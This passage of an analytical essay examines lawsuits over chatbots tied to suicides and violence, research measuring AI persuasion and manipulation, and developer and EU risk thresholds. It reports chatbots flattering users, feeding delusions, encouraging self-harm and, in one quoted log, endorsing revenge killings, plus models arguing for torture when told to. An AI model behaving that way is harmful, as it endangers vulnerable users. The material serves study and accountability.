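Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, was scathing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He wrote that stringing words together is speech, and that the only sensible question for a court was who the speaker was. He also called the line between defects in an app and the ideas in it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He cited an Illinois ruling on the game platform Roblox, in which the judge thought "addictive" was another way of calling the games engaging.

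Goldman added that an app could not be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring such checks. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, though the Court did not consider chatbots. His objection to the line itself is harder to answer.

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). But a court filing of January 7, 2026 shows that Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed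 Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The parties settled before a trial could test whether the design was defective.

### From the words to the design

Conway's distinction gave lawyers a good reason to base their complaints on design. In her Senate testimony, Garcia had objected to chatbots with memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI "deliberately aided, advised or encouraged" suicide through ChatGPT's design. Those verbs closely follow California's criminal ban on encouraging suicide. The parents' lawyers have taken an offence about what one person tells another and applied it to engineering decisions. They still rely on ChatGPT's words as evidence, including what they describe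 as four hours of conversation before his death.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI answered that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

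The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. This is clever because it concerns OpenAI's own statements about its products. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a state could win without any ruling on whether ChatGPT's replies are speech. The state would still have to prove that the product was unsafe, and much of its evidence would be what ChatGPT told people.

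The design choices that families and states complain about differ in how far a judge can assess them without reading the replies.

| Design choice | Can a judge describe it without the replies? |
|---|---|
| No age check | Yes |
| Memory that carries over between chats | Mostly, though the harm depends on how later replies use it |
| Human mannerisms | Partly: typing dots are a display feature, but "Uhm" is a word |
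| Flattery | Only by comparing replies with what users wrote |

The design choices that are easiest to separate from speech may have had little to do with a particular death, which would hurt the plaintiffs' case. For example, an age check would not have helped Shamblin, who was 23.

OpenAI denies that it sells a product. The National Law Review reports that the company's filings in the California cases call ChatGPT a "software based service". In one of the Florida State University cases, a widow has replied that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

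In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let one set of design claims against OpenAI continue. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025, had sued in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the two overlapped. He refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. The ruling addressed which court should hear the claims, not their merits, and the coordinated California cases were still undecided at the start of December.

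### Section 230

Internet companies have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a message on Facebook urging a teenager to die, Section 230 generally protects Facebook from a suit over it.

The defence fits a chatbot badly because the company's own system composes the reply. The statute also treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A company could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and responded to the user's prompt. This argument might help if the chatbot had merely quoted a web page, but the company's system generated the message "please do my sweet king" to Sewell.

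Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young people killed in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the claim was about Snap's own design and did not treat Snap as the publisher of anyone's message. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to use Section 230 to dismiss the state's claims about addictive features on TikTok.

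Neither case involved a chatbot, and Conway's ruling in *Garcia* does not mention Section 230. According to one National Law Review commentary, the defence is "highly unlikely" to succeed for AI companies, but another article in the same publication lists it among the questions that courts hearing cases against them may have to resolve.

A company would also find it awkward to use both defences at once, because it would like to claim the words as its own expression under the First Amendment but needs them to be someone else's under Section 230. Goldman suggests Character Technologies may have relied on its users' rights partly to avoid saying whether it was the publisher.

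### One sentence from an agreeable model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it called "overly supportive but disingenuous", as Lawdragon (2026) recounts. The company later explained that it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model trained this way can learn to agree with users.

Suppose an AI model writes, "You've clearly thought this through, and I trust your judgment." This is pleasant to a user who has just announced that she is leaving law school, but terrible to one who has written that he has decided to die tonight. Nobody could find the defect by inspecting the sentence alone.

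An engineer could test a model for a tendency to agree with users by running it on 1,000 pairs of simulated users. The users in each pair are in the same circumstances but have made opposite decisions about, for example, selling a house. If the model tells both users that they are right in 900 pairs, it is mostly echoing them. The engineer can report that figure without judging which decisions were right. To this extent Goldman is wrong, because a tendency to agree is a property of the system and a judge can describe it without favouring any idea.

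But the figure doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A chatbot that agrees with everyone about houses is a poor adviser, but few people would sue over it. To show a safety defect, the engineer has to include a pair in which one user has decided to die and the other has decided to live, and judge that agreeing with the first is much worse. Goldman is right at least that this judgment depends on what the reply supports.

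The same problem affects what a court can order. It could order the company to stop rewarding replies merely because users liked them, which would restrict no subject or opinion. Or it could forbid the model to support a decision to die while allowing it to support a decision to live. In Sunstein's terms, the second order discriminates by viewpoint, the kind of speech restriction American courts tolerate least. It also closely resembles the ban on encouraging suicide that the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down for human speakers. The first order is easier to defend, but it might not work, since the retrained model could still write a reply supporting a decision to die. A sceptical judge might also notice that the court issued the order because it feared what the replies would say.

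### What a product claim requires

Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, so a company that prints the wrong height for a mountain can be liable to a pilot's family. But in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two people relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court described charts as technical tools and the book as more like a guide to using one. A chatbot can be like a chart when someone asks it for a safe dose of a medicine, and more like a book when someone asks it whether life has meaning.

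If a court treats a chatbot as a product, its maker can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Adam Raine's parents rely on consumer expectations in their suit.

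A product can be defective even if nobody intended harm and the harm was not imminent. A model that wears someone down over six months can be as defective as one that urges him to act tonight. The use has to be foreseeable, but the company need not have wanted or advertised it. Chairmakers, for example, have to allow for people standing on chairs. Similarly, despairing people confide in chatbots, and OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of planning suicide.

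Weighing risks against benefits also lets a jury consider how a design affects legitimate users. A hypothetical chatbot supports a decision to die in 200 of every million conversations with people at risk. Another design would cut this to 20, but would needlessly interrupt 3,000 conversations with novelists and philosophy students. A jury could easily find the first design defective, because preventing 180 dangerous replies justifies 3,000 needless interruptions. If the safer design interrupted 300,000 conversations, or led people in despair to stop using the chatbot, the answer would be much less obvious. An incitement trial doesn't allow this comparison, since the jury considers one speaker's words and has no alternative design to compare.

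A family suing under product law must still prove that the defect caused the death. A state suing over misleading safety claims can usually seek penalties and an order to change the practice without proving that the practice caused a particular person's death.

Strict liability also worries people who value open discussion, for good reason. The judges in the mushroom case feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing their words and ideas. A chatbot company facing that risk might stop its model from discussing death at all, even with a hospice nurse. Under a negligence rule, by contrast, the company would have a defence if it had tested a safer design and reasonably rejected it because that design made the model useless to the nurse.

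## What counts as harmful persuasion and how it is measured

A jury that compares two chatbot designs needs to measure how dangerous each one is. A developer could count the replies that support a decision to die, count the replies that use manipulation, or measure how far people change their minds after a conversation. These measures might rank the two designs differently.

### Means and outcomes

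*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on someone's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is one form of manipulation. Later work at Google DeepMind builds on these definitions.

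Coercion falls outside persuasion because the person has no realistic way to refuse. Someone who hears "Drive the car or I'll break your arm" can still reason but has only one sensible choice. El-Sayed and colleagues considered coercion by AI largely hypothetical in 2024, since a chatbot could not carry out a physical threat. Suicide cases make the boundary harder to draw. The Massachusetts court wrote that Michelle Carter had overpowered Conrad Roy's will, which makes her words sound coercive, although the pressure it described was emotional.

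Some philosophers say that a manipulator must intend to manipulate. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one such definition, but they define manipulative AI output by its likely effects, regardless of intention. Their definition is close to the objective standard that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed for the law.

The definitions also distinguish harm in the means of influence from harm in the outcome. On this view, manipulation is wrong in itself because it disrespects a person's capacity to reason, though a good enough purpose can outweigh the wrong. Rational persuasion is usually permissible, but it can still lead to harm. In the paper's example, someone uses good evidence to persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to it.

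Honest persuasion can also aim at harm. Suppose a landlord has cheated a tenant out of his deposit and lied about it in court. A friend shows the tenant documents proving that the landlord has done this to five other people, explains correctly that the tenant has no further appeal, and argues that burning the landlord's van is the only justice the tenant will get. The facts are true and the friend hides nothing, but he is encouraging arson.

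Manipulation can be well intended. Suppose a helpline volunteer falsely tells a suicidal caller that her own brother died by suicide, and adds that she will blame herself forever if he hangs up. He stays on the line until an ambulance arrives. She has lied to him and exploited his guilt, but most people would forgive her.

A developer that tested only for manipulation would fail the volunteer and pass the friend. The law on encouragement would do the opposite, because it depends mainly on what the words support. Jaswant Singh Chail's companion reportedly told him "That's very wise", which involves no trick. A test for harmful persuasion therefore has to consider the act a reply favours. Manipulation should still be counted separately, partly because it bears on whether the listener's choice was free, as it did for the woman who expected a new body in Switzerland.

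### Four things a test can measure

Researchers use "persuasive" to describe several different properties of a model. The table sets each beside the legal question it most resembles.

| Measure | How a researcher might obtain it | Nearest legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Count the replies that try to persuade or encourage | Could these words encourage the act? |
| Efficacy on beliefs | Compare people's opinions after a conversation with those of a comparison group | Did the words change the listener's mind? |
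| Efficacy on behaviour | Compare what the two groups then do | Would the listener have acted anyway? |
| Real harm | Compare injuries or deaths with and without the chatbot | Did the words cause this harm? |

A model can do badly on one measure and well on another. A chatbot that repeats crude slogans in favour of violence has a high propensity but perhaps little efficacy, while a model that debates skilfully but refuses to argue for violence has a low propensity and perhaps high efficacy. The distinction is much like the one between an inchoate offence and manslaughter. Like manslaughter, the later rows are harder to establish because they depend on what would have happened without the words.

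### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, or APE, measures propensity. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, designed it to cover subjects too dangerous to try on people. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take one of 600 statements. There are 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful.
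2. They instruct the model under test to persuade a user that the statement is right.
3. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, with a belief of between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100.
4. The two models talk for three rounds.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the persuader's latest message was an attempt to persuade. A separate check picks out refusals.

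The evaluation's judge checks for content "with the apparent goal" of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not the simulated user changed his mind. Apparent goal is a workable substitute for the intention that English law requires.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the most harmful topics, such as torture and mass murder, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30 per cent of these cases, and GPT-4o did so in most. The researchers also showed that people could weaken the existing safeguards.

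GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics. When the researchers turned the same topics into requests for practical help, it refused all 100. OpenAI seems to have trained it much more thoroughly against assisting harm than against encouraging it, and the Minnesota Supreme Court drew roughly the same line for human speakers.

Three researchers checked the judge by labelling a sample of messages and taking the majority view. The judge agreed with the majority 84 per cent of the time. Random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 53 per cent agreement. This gives a kappa of 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell to 77 per cent on the most harmful topics. The sample deliberately included difficult messages and left out plain refusals, so the judge probably does better on ordinary messages.

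Results also depended somewhat on which models served as judge and listener. GPT-4o's rate of first-round persuasion attempts on the most harmful topics ranged from 56 to 74 per cent across these variations. The judge was poor at finer distinctions. When Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o how hard to push, on a 100-point scale, the judge identified the right level only 2 per cent of the time. A developer can probably trust such a judge to distinguish encouraging someone from merely informing them, but not to decide which of two encouraging replies is more forceful.

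APE's main limitation is that it instructs the model to persuade. This suits the threat from a malicious operator, such as whoever designed the Islamic State recruiter chatbot that Jonathan Hall encountered on Character.AI. It fits the lawsuits over suicides less well, because in most of them the families allege that the chatbot went along with an idea the user had raised, and do not allege that anybody instructed it to push the user towards death.

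In longer conversations of ten rounds, persuasion attempts became rarer as the exchange drifted off topic or turned into flattery. APE counts flattery as not attempting to persuade, but it may be the most dangerous reply to a user who has just announced a plan to hurt someone.

### Experiments that try to change people's minds

Researchers need human participants to measure efficacy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them then read cards that presented only one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. For one group of those who talked to the model, the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told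 it to use manipulative techniques. For the other group, they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, but left the methods to the model.

Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards. The percentages below come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. The first three rows include only people who started with the opposite opinion.

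| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Gave money to a policy group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model was far better than the cards at changing which fund people preferred. In the supplement study, it did worse than the cards unless the researchers told it to manipulate, perhaps because its safety training made its conversations about health dull. People in that study rated it as repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

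The model's advantage over the cards was also larger for opinions than for donations. On public policy, the share of opponents who changed sides was about 14 to 18 percentage points higher with the model, but donations rose by less than 3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the cards were slanted too, the table shows how much more a conversation achieves than a one-sided text, not the conversation's full effect.

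An automated judge looked for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear, guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Yet people in the two groups changed their minds about equally often, so a developer evidently can't measure a model's influence by counting manipulative replies.

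Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change. That doesn't prove they backfire, since the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The judge was also unreliable on difficult cases, which matter most. It judged 95 per cent of clear examples correctly, but only 57 per cent of a deliberately difficult set.

#### Politics, with and without a paid audience

The largest experiments concern political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical set-up, they moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect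 remained a month later.

Telling models to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other instruction tested, but it also made some of them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. A model can therefore appear to persuade rationally, by citing many facts, while often misinforming the listener. Giving the models personal details about the listener added less than half a point to their persuasive effect.

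Newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human experts over 18,978 conversations. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. This lead disappeared when the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, so it seems to depend on how much material a model can produce in a few minutes.

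The same project also measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser or, for comparison, to a chatbot that stuck to a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. This is good evidence that a chatbot can get people to do something, but about four and a half months later the researchers could not detect any influence on a new decision to donate. The models' effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations.

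Participants in these experiments are paid to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, into some participants' conversations whenever they fit. The arguments opposed the participant's own view.

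The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views are spread. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on the payment, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 per cent of voters and the open conversation 21 per cent.

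One reason was that 40 per cent of the people in the hidden campaign never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But this can't be the whole explanation. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the other 60 per cent was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open argument. The hidden arguments were also brief asides, and most people saw only a few.

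Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. That seems right when a company is trying to nudge millions of people on a subject they rarely discuss. Their conclusion is much less reassuring when a man tells his chatbot every night that he wants to die, because he raises the subject himself and may keep the conversation going for hours.

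### Conversations that went wrong

The closest evidence about such users comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some of these users came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

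The team used a model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. Because the stakes were higher for messages the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, two researchers read all of those. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent. The model's unchecked count would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half.

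After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9 per cent of the time. It discouraged violence after only 16.7 per cent of the 82 messages about it. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged or facilitated violence, 17 per cent in the text and 33.3 per cent beside a chart. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he blamed for the death of his "AI girlfriend". The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

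Conversations also ran more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who already intend to chat for a long time may be more inclined to it.

These logs cannot be used to estimate how common such replies are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide would have had no reason to answer the advertisement. A criminal trial has the same weakness, because it also starts from a bad outcome and works backwards. So does a study of psychiatrists' case notes that Moore and colleagues cite, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. AI companies hold far more representative records but publish mostly summary figures. The researchers urge them to share anonymised cases, including borderline ones in which nobody reported harm.

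#### Replaying the logs with newer models

Many earlier tests used invented users. In one, Yeung and colleagues simulated people with delusions and found that many models confirmed those delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from the real conversation logs of 18 harmed users. The researchers cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages and asked a different model for the next reply. They then restored the original transcript and repeated the process at the user's next message. A judging model scored every reply.

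The table gives some of the results. The middle column covers replies that endorsed or fed a delusion, for example by claiming that the chatbot was conscious. The last column covers replies that facilitated self-harm or violence.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
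| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 0.4% or less |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it did much better when the researchers asked it again (second row). They had chosen these excerpts because the replies were bad, and a model's answers vary, so a second attempt will often be better. Comparing a new model only with the original transcripts therefore overstates its progress. Compared with GPT-4o's second attempt, GPT-5.4's improvement is still large, from about 50 per cent to 16.

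When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. This fits Miranda Bogen's impression that guardrails weaken as conversations go on.

A reply that fails to discourage harm does not necessarily encourage it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0 per cent of the relevant replies, but the other 95 per cent may have been evasive or beside the point. A developer should count harmful replies and missed chances to help separately, because a change that improves one count can have no effect on the other.

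In a replayed transcript, the user's next message is always an answer to the old chatbot. If the new model had firmly denied being conscious at the start, the user might have closed the app, or argued for an hour until it gave in. The method is therefore a good test of how a model behaves when it takes over a conversation that has already gone badly, but a weaker test of whether the model would have let the conversation go badly.

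### What the substitutes can and cannot show

Nobody can run the most direct experiment, which would randomly assign people in despair to a chatbot that urges them to die or to one that doesn't, and then count the deaths. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and their own participants risked only a small bonus. Researchers therefore have good measurements of how chatbots affect opinions about transport or charity, but almost none of how they affect a decision to kill, a gap that substitute methods each fill in part.

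Political opinions are the most thoroughly studied substitute and probably the least similar. The political effects faded over months, which matters a great deal in an election, but a suicidal impulse that lasts only an evening can be fatal. The methods of persuasion may also differ. In the political experiments, the number of factual claims best predicted a model's success, whereas the worst replies in the court cases and logs are short and affectionate and contain few facts. A developer that judged risk by skill in debate could therefore easily approve a dangerous companion chatbot because it argues poorly about subjects such as tax.

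The small effect of personal details may not carry over to AI companions either. The political experiments gave the models details such as age, party and a stated opinion. A companion that has talked to a lonely user for months may have more intimate ones, such as his late mother's name and what he is most ashamed of.

Donations are a useful measure because they are real acts that cost money. But giving away 50 pence isn't frightening, and most people approve of Save the Children. To commit suicide or murder, a person has to overcome fear, conscience and usually the wishes of everyone they love, so an effect on donations may greatly overstate a model's power to bring about either. It may also understate that power, because the donors mostly had no history with the chatbot and talked to it for about ten minutes, while the users in the lawsuits were often isolated and had come to trust it.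 There is no good way to work out which error is larger.

The model that raises the most money in donations may not be the one to worry about most. In the Google DeepMind studies, how well the model did with investments was a poor guide to how well it did with supplements, so a developer should not assume that influence in one area carries over to violence. Hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an imaginary $1,000, are even weaker evidence than donations, because participants lose nothing by changing their answers.

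Simulated users are enough to test propensity but, like the scripted extremists in the Ourdream AI study, cannot show how the words would affect a person. They may also distort the measured rates. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants and found manipulative techniques in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3 per cent when it was not. With real people, the rates were 30.3 and 8.8 per cent. Simulation more than doubled both rates, but with simulated and real participants alike, the rate was roughly three times as high under the instruction to manipulate. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that simulated users are better for deciding which of two versions is worse than for estimating how often either will use manipulative techniques with the public.

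Real logs contain things the simulations lack, such as odd spelling, private jokes and the 350 messages of history. Their best use is to make tests more realistic. A developer could find the moments when real users wavered, such as when one asked whether the chatbot was role-playing, and build a test around each.

Researchers could also ethically test how well AI persuades people who are unwell, the group that matters most here, towards good ends. Persuasion of this kind is already measured. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in belief in conspiracy theories of 0.45 standard deviations after conversations with AI, across nine trials. The chat-log study by Moore and colleagues describes a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using a therapeutic chatbot than people on a waiting list, so a chatbot can evidently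 influence people who are unwell.

A developer could work with clinicians to test whether its model persuades people with suicidal thoughts to tell a friend or keep an appointment, and count how many do. This trial would measure a real decision by vulnerable people, which none of the political experiments can do. But many of those people would already partly want help, so the trial could not show how easily the same model might talk them out of seeking it.

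## Setting thresholds for developers

A developer that knows how often its model encourages self-harm still has to decide what rate is too high. Some AI companies and the European Union have published thresholds for manipulation, meaning results or capabilities that oblige a developer to act, for example by adding safeguards before release. Most of these thresholds seem designed to address election campaigns and mass propaganda, and they are not well suited to a lonely user's conversations with a chatbot.

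### Company thresholds

Google DeepMind has gone further than other developers in setting thresholds. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

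Staff run early warning tests before a new frontier model's first public release. If the results cross an "alert threshold", which is meant to give notice before a model reaches the critical level, staff assess how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan. A model that has reached the critical level can be released publicly only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

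The framework doesn't give a figure for "substantially" and describes the threshold as exploratory. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) linked it to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, so the company has a way to measure efficacy and propensity. But outsiders can't tell whether the results came close to the threshold. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

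The threshold also covers only misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to manipulate others. Nobody has suggested that such a person was behind the messages to Jaswant Singh Chail or Jonathan Gavalas. The framework recommends fairly modest security for manipulative models, partly because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for propaganda, which journalists can expose, but they do not see private conversations. Google DeepMind may also consider whether a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk, but a person who encourages a suicide could not argue in defence that somebody else would have done it.

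Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. So far the tier covers weapons, such as biological weapons, and AI systems that might escape human control. A chatbot that encourages individual users to kill themselves would fit such a tier better than the one for mass manipulation.

In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, the model at issue in the coordinated California lawsuits, a medium risk for persuasion, which was low enough for release. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of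 the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its published rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this was the big change he was "definitely not okay with". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), welcomed the update overall but objected that OpenAI no longer had to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular use. That change matters here too, because a business could fine-tune a general model to act as a companion.

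OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for politics, where the hidden campaign that Velez and colleagues ran had little effect, than for suicide. If a chatbot led one in every thousand of a million suicidal users to kill themselves, 1,000 people would die in separate homes, and no single event would look like a catastrophe.

Anthropic had already made a similar choice in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be risky but left persuasion out because it was not yet well enough understood. Others think persuasion can already be assessed. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion and manipulation as one of five risks to assess in the latest models.

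OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework defines three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it describes in terms of influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because the harm depends on how many accounts work together, but less sense for a suicidal user. A developer can simulate that conversation before release, while monitoring may find the problem only after someone has died.

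The same document classifies a model's autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin proposed. The list does not include encouraging suicide, which is a crime in England and California.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its immediate concerns were the hacking abilities of its newest models and a breach of another company's systems by one of them.

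### European thresholds

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must repeat the process, adding safeguards as necessary, until every risk is acceptable. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines harmful manipulation as distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A single 16-year-old user fits neither category, but the chapter also directs companies to consider risks to public mental health, which could include a pattern of encouragement across millions of conversations.

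One dangerous tendency that the chapter lists, "lawlessness", matters more for individual users. A lawless model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have. Under this heading, a developer could test whether its model does what the English encouragement offences forbid people to do.

The chapter also lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one already on sale when the code appeared in July 2025, as GPT-4o was. A company can't use a model as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, and the lawsuits filed since would probably count as such grounds. But any rule that compares a model with its predecessor works only if the predecessor was safe enough.

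The AI Act itself sets a threshold that isn't voluntary. Article 5(1)(a), which sits beside the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, prohibits an AI system if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
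- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or somebody else.

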